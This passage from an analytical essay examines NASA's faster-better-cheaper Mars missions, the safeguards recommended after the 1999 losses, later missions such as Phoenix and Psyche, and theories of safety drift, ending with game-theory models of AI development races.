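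| Total losses | 1 of 10 (10%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Partial failures | 2 of 10 (20%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |

The cheap missions did worse, but there were more of them. If the six total losses had fallen at random, the cheap group would have had at least five of them more than a quarter of the time. Two of its five losses are debatable, because HETE never separated from its rocket and NASA cancelled Clark before launch, partly for cost overruns. But adding Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander would bring the cheap missions to seven losses out of 20, or 35%.

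Mosher and colleagues thought that more testing or simulation could have prevented many of the failures. For example, WIRE's electronics produced a power surge when switched on, which blew off the telescope's cover too early, and the coolant boiled away in the sunlight. As with the touchdown fault, a brief, predictable signal reached equipment that could act on it only once. Spacecraft built under different managers at different centres therefore had similar gaps in their testing, which gives the boards' view some support.

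Four of the six failures in McCurdy's count came in 1999. Ward, a US Air Force officer who defends the policy, argues that a flawed method would have produced failures throughout. He suggests instead that people may have become tired or overconfident, or that NASA pushed too far. The Stephenson board's view was close to the last of these. Its second report sketched a graph in which NASA kept asking for more while cutting costs, and risk stayed low for a while before climbing steeply. A policy that kept increasing this pressure until missions failed would produce a cluster of failures like the one in 1999. Three of the four failures that year also came from JPL's Mars missions, so they were hardly independent.

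### Success per dollar

Ward mainly argues that NASA should measure successes per dollar rather than the failure rate, because it has limited money but no limit on the number of attempts. The policy's 16 missions, of which ten succeeded and six failed, together cost less than Cassini, a large traditional mission to Saturn.

Mosher and colleagues had tried to measure this. They multiplied the number of instruments on each spacecraft by the months that the instruments worked, then divided by the mission's cost. FAST, a small satellite with four instruments that ran for three years, scored 4 × 36 = 144 instrument-months, and a failed mission scored nothing. The traditional missions returned far more science each, with an average of 305 instrument-months to the cheap missions' 79. But the cheap missions returned 0.82 instrument-months per million dollars and the traditional ones 0.52, so the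 cheap ones gave about 57% more for the money. (The paper's conclusion gives 74%, which does not match its own figures.)

The Mars losses would not have reversed this result. If the orbiter and the lander had added $350 million in costs and no science, the cheap missions would still have returned about 0.68 instrument-months per million dollars. NASA also loses less money when a cheap mission fails. The five total losses among the cheap missions cost $215 million altogether, while losing Mars Observer cost $942 million.

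Dillon and Madsen (2015), in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. They examined all of NASA's uncrewed missions launched from 1974 to 2007 and found that missions from the faster, better, cheaper era led to more scientific publications per dollar than the others. In their view, the stigma of the 1999 failures kept NASA from learning from the policy's successes.

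The measures are crude. Counting instrument-months gives a small magnetometer the same weight as the best camera ever sent to Jupiter, and counting papers has much the same problem. Even if ten small missions all succeed, they may not be able to do what one large mission can. The number of attempts is also limited, because launch opportunities for Mars are rare and JPL was already short of experienced managers. Ward concedes that a low-cost program with many failures is unattractive when astronauts are on board, so his argument works only where a failure loses little more than the mission.

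Measuring success per dollar can also justify spending more on checks. Mosher and colleagues calculated that the cheap missions would have returned 0.97 instrument-months per million dollars if none had failed, 18% more than they actually did. NASA could therefore have spent up to 18% more on every mission without lowering its return per dollar, provided that the money prevented every failure. Few checks are that effective, but some of those that Mars '98 missed would have cost almost nothing, such as unfolding the lander's legs again after rewiring the sensors. Accepting some losses to keep missions cheap is reasonable, but it doesn't justify skipping a test like that.

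### Low-cost missions today

Recent studies are less favourable to very cheap missions. Ari Koeppel and Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, analysed 90 NASA science missions launched between 1994 and 2023. According to Universe Today's *Why NASA’s Cheapest Missions Produce the Least Science*, nine missions costing less than $100 million returned no science. Six failed between $100 million and $450 million, where there were many more successes, and none failed above $450 million. No planetary mission under $100 million led to a paper with more than 100 citations.

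AAU, an association of American research universities, reports that mid-cost missions, at $250 million to $750 million, produced the most high-impact science per dollar. In *The Space Advocate* (2026), Dreier put the best range higher, at $500 million to $1 billion, and added that it varies by field. In November 2026 The Planetary Society released a larger study of 143 missions. Its main finding was that the cheapest missions cannot replace larger ones (*New Planetary Society study finds that NASA’s cheapest science*).

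This conflicts less with Dillon and Madsen than it seems to. Much of what NASA called cheap in the 1990s would now count as mid-priced. NEAR, which orbited and landed on an asteroid, cost about $210 million, or roughly $400 million in today's money. The new findings are mainly a warning about spending much less than that.

NASA's SIMPLEx programme of small planetary missions has had poor results so far. Koeppel, in *Lower-cost space missions like NASA's ESCAPADE are starting to deliver exciting science*, writes that three of its five missions failed after launch, from equipment problems that a more traditional programme might have caught. A fourth is in storage. The fifth, ESCAPADE, left for Mars in November 2025 and should start returning science in about 2028. NASA puts such missions in class D, its category for missions that can tolerate the most risk. Koeppel counts 21 class D missions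 since 2009. None launched on schedule, only four stayed within budget, and NASA cancelled four before launch.

Even so, NASA is moving towards cheaper missions again. *More missions, more often* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the agency is changing how it selects and develops science missions in order to cut costs and launch sooner. *A New Era of Space Science* (McElroy, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting at Caltech where 26 specialists looked for ways to make missions much cheaper without losing scientific impact. Jared Isaacman argued, as the nominee to lead NASA, that ten missions at $100 million each would be better than one at $1 billion.

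If ten small missions each had only a 40% chance of working, NASA could expect about four successes. If the missions failed independently, the chance of losing all ten would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Mars '98 also split its money between two spacecraft, but both depended on the same contractor, the same small office at JPL and the same tight budget, so one problem could affect both.

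## The safeguards the boards recommended and NASA's record since

Nine more NASA orbiters, landers and rovers have reached Mars since the 1999 losses, and all nine worked. (Two small ESCAPADE orbiters are still on their way.) The long list of safeguards the boards gave NASA in 2000 probably helped, but NASA also spent much more on most of these missions. And in 2022 a review of the Psyche asteroid mission, again led by Thomas Young, found that JPL had too few experienced people for its work.

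### What each safeguard was meant to stop

The Casani board made 22 recommendations in its report for JPL. The Stephenson board's second report for NASA includes a checklist of about 100 questions for managers and reviewers, and the Young team listed lessons for senior managers in its summary for NASA. Much of this advice overlaps. The table pairs the main safeguards with the failures that prompted them.

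| What went wrong | Safeguard | Board |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own manager chaired the lander's subsystem reviews | A technical expert from outside the project chairs them | Casani |
| The project closed concerns without asking the people who had raised them | Each answer goes back to the person who raised the concern | Casani |
| One engineer worked alone in many key areas | No important task depends on a single person | Casani |
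| Staff worked 60 to 80 hours a week for long periods | Senior managers must approve, for example, more than 60 hours a week for over eight weeks | Casani |
| Deep Space 2 flew without a powered impact test | Anyone departing from "test as you fly" must justify it, arrange a substitute such as independent validation, and get senior approval | Casani |
| Nobody tested the touchdown software with a brief false signal | Testers deliberately feed faults into the software (fault injection) | Casani |
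| Mars '98 had no full fault tree before launch | Projects draw up fault trees early | Stephenson, Young |
| The orbiter had no assurance staff of its own during the flight | Assurance staff cover every phase and have their own line to senior managers | Stephenson |
| Late reviewers relied on the project's account of its software | An adversarial "red team" studies the project from the start | Stephenson |
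| Mars '98 had too little margin | Projects hold reserves, and those short of money get more or consider cancellation | Stephenson, Young |
| The lander sent no data during its descent | Spacecraft send telemetry during every critical event | All three |
| NASA launched Deep Space 2 before it was ready | "If not ready—do not launch" | Young |

The Casani board deliberately limited reviewers' power. A reviewer who disliked a project's answer could take the concern to senior managers but could not veto the decision. The project manager would stay in charge, but could no longer close a concern on the contractor's word without the reviewer finding out. The Stephenson board wanted the managers of NASA's permanent engineering departments to approve the choice of reviewers, and it thought a review should not count as finished until the right people had taken part.

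Under the Stephenson board's plan, assurance staff would work "shoulder-to-shoulder" with a project and report to its manager, but they would also have a separate line to the head of their NASA centre and, if necessary, to the agency's leaders. This is a sensible compromise, because sitting with the engineers would help inspectors catch a lot they would otherwise miss, and the separate line would let them report bad news they may find hard to bring to a manager with a launch date to meet.

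The red team would be "aggressive, almost adversarial" and would mix veterans with newer people, most of them from other NASA centres or outside the agency. It would start early enough to question the requirements and the test plan. JPL's own Red Team for the lander started only after the orbiter's loss, when the lander was about two months from Mars and nobody could test its hardware any more.

Fault injection is probably the safeguard most likely to have saved the lander. Testers could have switched on one leg sensor for 20 milliseconds as the legs unfolded, then switched it off and let the simulated descent continue. The engines would have stopped at 40 metres. But this test depends on someone thinking to try a brief signal, and the project's testers had tried only a permanent one. The Casani board wanted such tests to find the software's limits and search for hidden flaws, rather than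 only confirm that it met its requirements.

The Stephenson board also suggested ways to measure whether the safeguards were working. Reviewers would meet randomly chosen staff one to one and ask about worries that had not come up in the formal review. Projects would count near misses, "diving catches" (serious errors caught just in time) and problems that staff had known about but never reported. Such an interview in the summer of 1999 might well have revealed the navigators' doubts about the orbiter.

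NASA would also compare its risk estimates with what happened. In the board's example, if every project launches with an estimated risk below 5% but 30% of missions fail, the estimates need revising. This comparison is difficult because NASA flies few missions. If ten missions each have a 5% risk, at least one will fail about 40% of the time, so a single loss is weak evidence that the estimates are wrong. Three or more losses would happen only about 1% of the time, so they would suggest the estimates were too low, but NASA would have that evidence only after losing three spacecraft.

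### Rules that depend on a manager's approval

Several of the safeguards require a senior manager to approve an exception, but the 1999 losses give some reason to doubt that this helps. Senior managers at JPL and NASA Headquarters agreed to drop the Deep Space 2 impact test after an open discussion, and they also agreed to leave out the lander's telemetry. If the Casani board's rule on testing had required only their approval, Deep Space 2 would have flown in the same state. The useful part of the rule is the substitute check, because it gives managers new evidence about whether the device works.

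The overtime rule has the same weakness. The Casani board wanted excessive contractor overtime to require approval from both the contractor's senior managers and JPL's project manager, but a manager with a fixed launch date and a late project will probably approve the extra hours. The contractor would still have to ask, though, and JPL would have learned from a request for months of 80-hour weeks that Lockheed Martin was struggling. The Young team also thought contractors should have to formally notify NASA of risks and departures from normal practice.

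The rule "If not ready—do not launch" works only when someone knows that the spacecraft is not ready. It would have stopped Deep Space 2, whose managers knew what they had not tested. It would probably not have stopped the orbiter or the lander, because nobody knew about the wrong units or the touchdown fault before launch. The rule therefore depends on other safeguards to find faults.

### What the boards did not want

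None of the boards wanted NASA to go back to flying a few large missions. The Stephenson board wrote that a return to long, expensive projects was "simply not warranted". It wanted department managers to answer for the success of missions at their centres, and it wanted NASA to review contractors' work more rigorously. It said twice that holding managers accountable did not mean having NASA staff supervise every task a contractor performed.

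The Casani board warned against deciding to "reject out of hand" the methods that Mars '98 and Deep Space 2 had used to save money. It preferred to keep and improve these methods, which included replacing some tests with analysis.

The Young team also thought that faster, better, cheaper should continue, and it argued in its full report for NASA that no other approach could achieve the agency's goals within a feasible budget. That may have been true, but it does not show that cheap missions could be made reliable for the same money. Neither the Casani nor the Stephenson board estimated what its recommendations would cost. Some, such as replying to a reviewer, cost almost nothing, but others, such as a second engineer in every key area, could add a good deal to the cost of a small project.

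### The cancelled lander that became Phoenix

NASA accepted the criticism. Goldin called the Young team's report "superb" in a statement from NASA (2000). Weiler said, "We found the boundary, and we are stepping back from that boundary," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*. FlightGlobal reported that NASA had cancelled the lander it planned to launch in 2001 and would send only an orbiter. Weiler's office also promised more realistic budgets and said future missions would probably stay in contact with Earth during critical phases.

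The 2001 lander was very similar to Mars Polar Lander. Spaceflight Now reported that its touchdown sensors tripped in four of five tests in which engineers unfolded its legs, and that Young said the lander would have failed in all four. If Mars Polar Lander had landed safely, the 2001 lander could have flown with the same fault.

The orbiter, Mars Odyssey, launched in April 2001, reached Mars that October, and worked for more than 20 years. NASA put the lander into storage and decided in 2003 to reuse it for Phoenix, a mission to look for ice in the Martian Arctic.

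The Casani board had recommended that engineers working on this lander correct the touchdown software, add a transmitter for the descent, and test the landing engines with at least three firing under realistic control. It also wanted them to make sure the landing radar could not mistake the discarded heat shield for the ground. The board added that following these recommendations would not guarantee success, and that the project should keep looking for other problems.

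That was good advice, because the Phoenix team later found many more problems in the landing system. Phoenix launched in August 2007 and landed safely in May 2008, sending data all the way down.

Phoenix is the closest this history comes to a controlled experiment. NASA flew much the same lander design twice, first with thin testing and then with thorough testing, and only the second lander survived. But the Phoenix team also had several more years and knew how the first lander had probably failed. The mission also cost about $420 million, including launch and operations, even though NASA had already built much of the spacecraft. Mars '98 developed two spacecraft for about $190 million, excluding launch and operations.

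Phoenix is useful evidence because its engineers can point to particular faults that particular tests exposed. A safe landing alone would have been much weaker evidence, since a poorly tested spacecraft can also land safely by luck.

### Paying to wait

NASA later postponed two Mars missions that were not ready, at considerable cost. The table also includes Psyche, which is not a Mars mission but required a similar decision.

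| Mission | Planned launch | Actual launch | What was not ready | Cost of waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity (rover) | Autumn 2009 | November 2011 | Motors and electronics | About $400 million | Landed in August 2012 and far outlasted its planned two years |
| InSight (lander) | March 2016 | May 2018 | Vacuum container for the seismometer | About $154 million | Landed in November 2018; the seismometer worked, but a heat probe could not dig in |
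| Psyche (asteroid orbiter) | August to October 2022 | October 2023 | Guidance software and its testing | NASA delayed a Venus mission to help pay for it | Due to reach its asteroid in 2029 |

Curiosity cost about $2.5 billion, up from an early plan of about $1.6 billion. Its motors were late, and in December 2008 NASA decided that the team could not finish and test everything by the following autumn. The next chance to reach Mars was 26 months later, so NASA had to keep paying the team for two more years.

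InSight's main instrument, a French-built seismometer that could detect tiny ground movements, needed a near-perfect vacuum around it. The vacuum container leaked, engineers repaired it, and it leaked again. NASA called off the launch in December 2015, about three months before it was due.

The delay added about 23% to InSight's budget of $675 million. If the mission was worth what it cost, waiting made sense as long as it raised the chance of success by more than 23 percentage points. It clearly did, because the lander could have done little on Mars without its seismometer. But by the same calculation, a manager should launch if they only suspect a hidden fault and think two more years of testing would raise the chance of success by ten points.

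This helps to explain why "if not ready, do not launch" is easier to follow when engineers have found a leaking container. The Mars '98 engineers had no comparable evidence of the project's worst faults. A project that tests too little will find fewer reasons to wait, so it may look more ready than one that tests properly.

### Psyche and the return of understaffing

NASA selected Psyche in 2017 to study a metal-rich asteroid. It belongs to the Discovery Program, which began in the 1990s with missions limited to $150 million, but by 2022 Psyche's cost had reached $985 million, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Addresses Far-Reaching Issues In Psyche Mission Delay*. JPL managed the project. Maxar, which mainly built communications satellites for Earth orbit, supplied the spacecraft's body under a fixed-price contract.

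In June 2022, less than two months before the launch window opened, NASA called off Psyche's launch. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Keeps Psyche, But VERITAS Pays the Price* explains that the team had run out of time to test the guidance software, though nobody had found a fault in it. NASA and JPL then asked Young to lead a review. His board interviewed 77 people, and NASA's *Psyche IRB Recommendations* (2022) contains the board's findings and the agency's replies.

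The last version of the guidance software had reached the test equipment about eight months late, with hundreds of settings still undecided. JPL's test equipment did not work properly with Maxar's simulation of the spacecraft, and about 1,000 requirements still needed checking. The board thought other problems, including unfinished work on the spacecraft's fault protection, could have delayed the launch on their own.

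A shortage of people was behind this. JPL was working on six large projects at once, along with many smaller ones, and the board called the mismatch between work and staff a root cause. Psyche had no chief engineer, and nobody had overall technical charge of its guidance system, a striking gap given that its guidance software was late. Many people had too little experience for their jobs and too little mentoring, and some burned out or left.

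People on the project had raised alarms, but the board described a culture of "prove there is a problem", in which managers expected proof before granting more time or money. Oberg had made much the same complaint about the managers of Mars Climate Orbiter. This standard is hard to meet on an understaffed project because the people who would have to gather the proof are already too busy.

By 2022, NASA had versions of many of the safeguards that the boards had wanted in 2000. They had mixed results on Psyche:

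| Safeguard | What happened on Psyche |
|---|---|
| A standing board of independent reviewers | It identified the schedule as the largest risk at two reviews, then accepted the project's assurances |
| A separate channel for technical dissent | Nobody used it formally |
| Department managers who check and support projects | Too few had the necessary experience, and some felt they had no authority to act |
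| Enough people for every important task | Two key engineering posts were empty |
| Candid reporting of risk | The project rated many risks yellow and none red, as its managers disliked "going red" |
| "If not ready, do not launch" | NASA did not launch |

The failure of the independent reviewers is the most instructive. They warned about the schedule in May and December 2020. The project replied that it had dealt with the problem, and everyone, including the reviewers, accepted this. The reviewers then held no further review for a long time, so they could not see whether the plan was working.

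The Casani board recommended that the person who raised a concern get an answer, but that is not enough if the answer is only a plan. Young's board recommended that NASA track each plan until someone confirmed that the project had carried it out. It also wanted reviewers to get updates between their main reviews.

JPL's senior managers held their own reviews, but they used standard questions that covered too little about software, and they concentrated on hardware when the project did. More reviews of this kind would not have helped much. Experienced guidance engineers brought in late soon saw that the project might miss the launch window, probably because they examined the work itself while managers were looking at charts about it.

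Psyche may not have been a simple repeat of Mars '98. The COVID-19 pandemic kept people apart, and the board found that staff exchanged valuable information at the 2021 Christmas party, their first meeting in person in more than a year and a half. Private space companies were also hiring JPL's engineers at higher salaries. Two of the board's members may have been quick to notice familiar problems, since Young had led one of the inquiries in 2000 and Steven Battel had served on the Casani board. Five of the 16 members worked at JPL, but as with the earlier inquiries, this makes their criticism of the laboratory more believable.

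In a briefing, Young warned NASA's science advisers that without urgent action there would be "more “Psyches” and potentially in-flight failures" (NASA, *Psyche Independent Review Board*, 2022). The board suggested, among other things, that JPL start no new flight projects until it had enough staff, or cancel or delay an existing one.

NASA delayed VERITAS, a mission to Venus, by about three years so that experienced staff could finish other work, according to JPL's *As Psyche Mission Moves Forward, NASA Responds to Independent Review*. NASA also needed the money to cover Psyche's overrun, as SpacePolicyOnline's *JPL Wins Kudos for Response to Psyche IRB Recommendations* points out, though VERITAS had nothing to do with Psyche's problems.

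The board returned in the spring of 2023, and its follow-up report for NASA (2023) praised JPL for adding experienced leaders and keeping Psyche's staffing stable. The project had used about one of its three months of spare time, and the board judged an October launch credible. It still had some concerns. The project had time for one more major release of its flight software before launch, but engineers would be able to do only limited retesting to check that the changes had not broken anything. The project also put off some work on operations at the asteroid until after launch, which seems reasonable because the spacecraft would take about six years to get there.

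The board gave its lowest grade, "inadequate", to NASA's efforts to improve the standing review boards. NASA agreed only in part, replying that this needed agency-wide action, which was under way. More than 20 years after the Casani board criticised how concerns were closed on Mars '98, NASA still had not solved the problem. Psyche launched on 13 October 2023.

### What nine successes prove

Four of NASA's six Mars missions in the 1990s failed: Mars Observer, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2. None of the nine spacecraft since then has failed (Odyssey, Spirit, Opportunity, Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, Phoenix, Curiosity, MAVEN, InSight and Perseverance). If the four failures had been distributed at random among all 15, the chance that all four would be in the earlier group is about 1%.

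But these 15 cases are not independent. The orbiter, the lander and the probes shared a budget crisis and some staff, and Spirit and Opportunity shared a design. If the 1999 losses count as one failure and the twin rovers as one success, there are two failures among 12 cases, and both would fall in the earlier group by chance about 9% of the time. NASA's Mars missions probably did become more reliable, but nine successes out of nine is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

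It is even harder to say why, because NASA changed many things at about the same time, and no mission separates the effect of outside chairs from that of better testing. Some changes also had other causes. For example, NASA set up its separate channel for technical dissent after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

Larger budgets could also explain the improvement. Perseverance cost about $2.7 billion, and even Phoenix had a far larger budget than Mars Polar Lander. Later landers also benefited from Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, whose camera could show boulders at possible landing sites. NASA made its changes after an unusually bad year, so some improvement was likely even if the changes had no effect.

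NASA's record beyond Mars was worse. In August 2002 it lost CONTOUR, a comet mission run by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, when the spacecraft fired its main rocket motor. The spacecraft was sending no telemetry during the burn, so investigators again had to infer a probable cause. In 2004 the Genesis capsule, which was bringing back samples of the solar wind, crashed in Utah because the sensors meant to trigger its parachutes were upside down in the design. Lockheed Martin built Genesis and JPL managed it. Both missions began in the 1990s, so their failures may reflect the old methods more than the new ones, but the lessons from Mars apparently did not quickly reach projects already under way.

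Of the recommended safeguards, realistic testing has the most evidence behind it, because engineers on Phoenix and InSight found serious faults that way. Psyche offers some support for bringing in outside experts who examine the work directly. No comparable evidence shows that outside chairs or limits on overtime have saved a spacecraft. They may well have done so, but there is no record of the mistakes that engineers avoided because they were rested.

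### What more assurance costs

Binder and Rustan were partly right to warn Congress that more oversight would make NASA slow and expensive again, as the later rise in the cost of Discovery missions suggests. Oversight burdens small missions most, because many reviews cost about the same whatever the size of the spacecraft. If preparing for reviews takes $3 million of staff time, for example, that is 0.3% of a $1 billion mission but 6% of a $50 million one. Small teams also have nobody to spare, so the engineer who writes the slides for a review is often the one who should be running the tests.

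NASA partly accepted this complaint, and in 2017 its science office relaxed its requirements for small class D missions. The SIMPLEx programme's results so far are discouraging, but its missions were extremely cheap, and it is not clear that more reviews would have saved them.

Mosher and colleagues' figures imply that raising spending on the cheap missions of the 1990s by more than 18% would not have been worthwhile, even if the extra money had prevented every failure. The Young team's estimate of the budget shortfall on Mars '98 was well above 18%. If NASA had raised every cheap mission's budget by 30%, it would have lost fewer spacecraft but probably gotten less science per dollar.

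The calculation leaves out the 1999 losses, which would raise the break-even point somewhat, and most cheap missions may not have been as short of money as Mars '98. It also treats assurance as a single package. Even the smallest mission could afford the cheapest safeguards, but a full set of independent reviews is much harder to justify for a spacecraft whose loss NASA can accept.

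## Theories of how pressure reduces safety

Some theories of how pressure reduces safety describe how checks weaken within a single organisation. Others, many of them written about AI, describe how rivals push one another into taking risks. NASA's Mars losses are a fair test of the single-organisation theories but a poor test of the competition theories, because NASA was not racing anyone to Mars.

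### Rasmussen's hidden boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if costs rise too far, staff can't accept the workload if it grows too heavy, and accidents happen if working practices become too loose.

People keep trying small changes in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of molecules in a gas. Over time, though, these changes tend to move work towards the safety boundary, because managers push for lower costs and staff prefer whatever takes less effort. People notice a tight budget or a long day, but they usually can't see how close they are to an accident.

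Backup protections make it harder to see when pressure is reducing safety. Suppose an inspector skips a check, expecting a tester to catch any fault, and the tester then shortens the test, assuming the inspector has done the check. Nothing goes wrong either time, but each decision is safe only if the other person does the full job, and neither knows what the other has dropped. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay steadily where cost pressure dominates. One of his examples was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, where people responsible for different parts of the operation had each tried to save money or time in their own area.

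On this view, the mistake that finally triggers an accident matters less than it seems to, because if someone had prevented it, another would probably have done the same damage later. Rasmussen also warned that investigators can easily find somebody who broke a rule, because hardly anyone follows work rules to the letter. (Civil servants can go on strike simply by following all of theirs.)

He doubted that wider safety margins would help for long, since people tend to use them up. Safety campaigns work only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it.

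### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986 after the failure of an O-ring, a rubber seal in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Hot gas had been damaging these seals for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the launch was a disastrous mistake and not misconduct. The usual account is that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode their engineers. According to a summary in The Field Guide, Vaughan found that nobody had broken any rules or gambled with lives they knew to be in danger.

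She called the process behind the mistake "the normalisation of deviance". Engineers find something that should not be happening, study it and decide that the system can tolerate it. The next flight returns safely, which seems to confirm their judgement, so they accept a slightly larger deviation the next time. NASA's engineers tried to protect the O-rings with heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the shuttle kept returning safely.

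In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why engineers did not recognize the warnings at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none. Some were weak, because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Others became so frequent that engineers took them as a sign the shuttle was behaving as expected.

Rasmussen's drift requires something to push people towards the boundary, but normalisation can happen through a series of honest technical judgements alone, and could in principle happen at an organisation with plenty of time and money. Easing the budget should therefore slow the drift, but it won't help with an anomaly that everyone has already agreed to accept unless somebody reopens the question.

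Vaughan also found pressure at NASA. The agency always stopped flying to fix a clear danger, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. But its schedule and resources left no room to thoroughly study ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to be surviving. Pressure therefore raised the amount of evidence engineers needed to stop a launch.

She also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people who oversee it, even if nobody conceals anything. NASA's senior reviewers depended on each project's own analysis. Its safety staff depended on the agency for funding and could not run independent tests. After Challenger, NASA created a safety office at its headquarters, but safety offices at its field centres still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

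### How well the theories fit the Mars losses

Rasmussen's account fits Mars Climate Orbiter well. JPL saved money on navigators, the project did not test the ground software end to end, and nobody prepared the fifth correction manoeuvre in time. The mission could have survived any one of these gaps if the other checks had worked, but apparently nobody could see them all at once. The units error was also the kind of ordinary slip that Rasmussen expected to set off an accident.

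But Rasmussen described gradual movement toward the boundary, whereas Mars '98 began close to it because NASA had fixed the budget and launch date at the start. Any drift happened mostly between projects, when NASA followed Pathfinder by asking for two spacecraft for slightly less money. Deep Space 2 fits the theory less well because its managers knew which test they were dropping and went ahead even though they could see at least part of the risk.

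Normalisation of deviance fits the Mars losses only loosely. It occurs when people come to accept an anomaly because it keeps recurring without harm, but a spacecraft arrives at Mars only once. Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signals had appeared in tests, but nobody had recognised the danger, so nobody could have judged it acceptable. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators worked with conflicting figures for about five months, but they kept asking about them and had not decided that they were harmless. The closest match is probably the belief at JPL, after 30 years of success, that reaching Mars orbit was routine.

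Structural secrecy fits much better. More than 50 experts examined the lander's descent and accepted Lockheed Martin's description of the software, just as the shuttle's reviewers had relied on project engineers. The Mars '98 project also closed reviewers' concerns based on the contractor's own answers.

### The problem of hindsight

Drift is easy to see after an accident. Whether dropping a test looks like efficiency or drift depends on whether the team then loses its spacecraft. Rasmussen's model fits either outcome, because if no accident happens, one can always say that the team had not yet reached the boundary. Vaughan avoids some of this hindsight bias by reconstructing what engineers knew at the time. But if dangerous anomalies look harmless until after an accident, engineers can't use her account to decide which current anomalies to worry about.

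The best reply to this objection is the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam from the fuel tank had been hitting shuttles for years, and NASA had come to accept it. Vaughan had published her theory in 1996, and the investigators who compared Columbia with Challenger found few differences. The two accidents together support the theory better than Challenger alone. However, Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia investigation, and because both cases were failures, they cannot show how many of the anomalies NASA accepted were harmless.

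An organisation could test for drift before an accident happens by counting how many planned tests successive projects skip, how many exceptions their managers approve and how often reviewers disagree with decisions to close concerns. If these numbers rise as budgets tighten, the organisation is drifting. The counts would not show where the safety boundary is, but they would show managers that they were moving towards it.

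### A model of a race

Rasmussen blamed much of the pressure on aggressive competition between companies, while Vaughan traced NASA's to political decisions about its budget. But neither theory works out how far competitors will push one another to cut safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has a few simple rules:

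- Each of n teams has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins the race and builds the AI.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

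The parameter e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to be far apart, so skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

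Suppose two teams have µ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows either team's capability. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and the AI always works, so each team's expected payoff is 0.5. If one team lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 59.5% of the time, and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The other team's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, so it has a reason to cut its safety too.

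They stop cutting when a further cut no longer pays. Suppose both teams are at safety level s, and one of them cuts by another 0.01:

- Its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth s more than losing, so it gains 0.01 × s.
- Its AI becomes 0.01 less likely to work. This matters only in the half of cases where it wins, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5.

The gain and the loss are equal at s = 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Each team now expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That is half of what each would get if they could agree on complete safety, an outcome neither team can reach alone.

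In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = µ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
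|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Adding a third team makes a disaster more likely, unless teams know only their own capability and µ is large enough. In that case, extra teams reduce the risk because a weak, reckless team is less likely to win. Reducing enmity also makes a disaster less likely. Making every team's capability public can increase the risk, because teams that know nothing about capability can't react to a close rival, while a leading team that knows its lead can be only as careful as that lead allows. At enmity 1, for example, a team that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2.

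### What the race model assumes

The results in the table follow from rules that are assumptions. The percentages depend heavily on µ, which nobody knows how to measure. With µ = 2, for example, two teams that know nothing about capabilities would choose complete safety however hostile they were.

The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. This is plausible for testing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a developer who delays a release to test more may lose customers to less cautious competitors. Less plausibly, the model assumes that the smallest lead decides the race, that only the winner can cause a disaster, that teams choose their level of safety once and never react to one another, and that no customers or courts punish an unsafe product.

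The Mars losses suggest another weakness in the model, in which every team knows exactly how safe it is. Lockheed Martin did not know that the lander's software contained a fatal fault. If the two teams in the example chose a safety level of 0.5, but unnoticed gaps in their checks left the true level at 0.4, the probability of disaster would be 60%. Competition may therefore lead managers to accept some risk, and the processes that Rasmussen and Vaughan described may then expose them to more than they accepted.

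### Models that change the result

Later work has weakened the finding about information. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which luck plays a part, so a small lead makes a team more likely to win but does not guarantee it. In this model, when capabilities are revealed, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close take less care over safety.

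*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a stronger reason for openness. In its model, two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. A firm deciding whether to keep holding back needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. This problem cannot arise in a model where each firm chooses only once.

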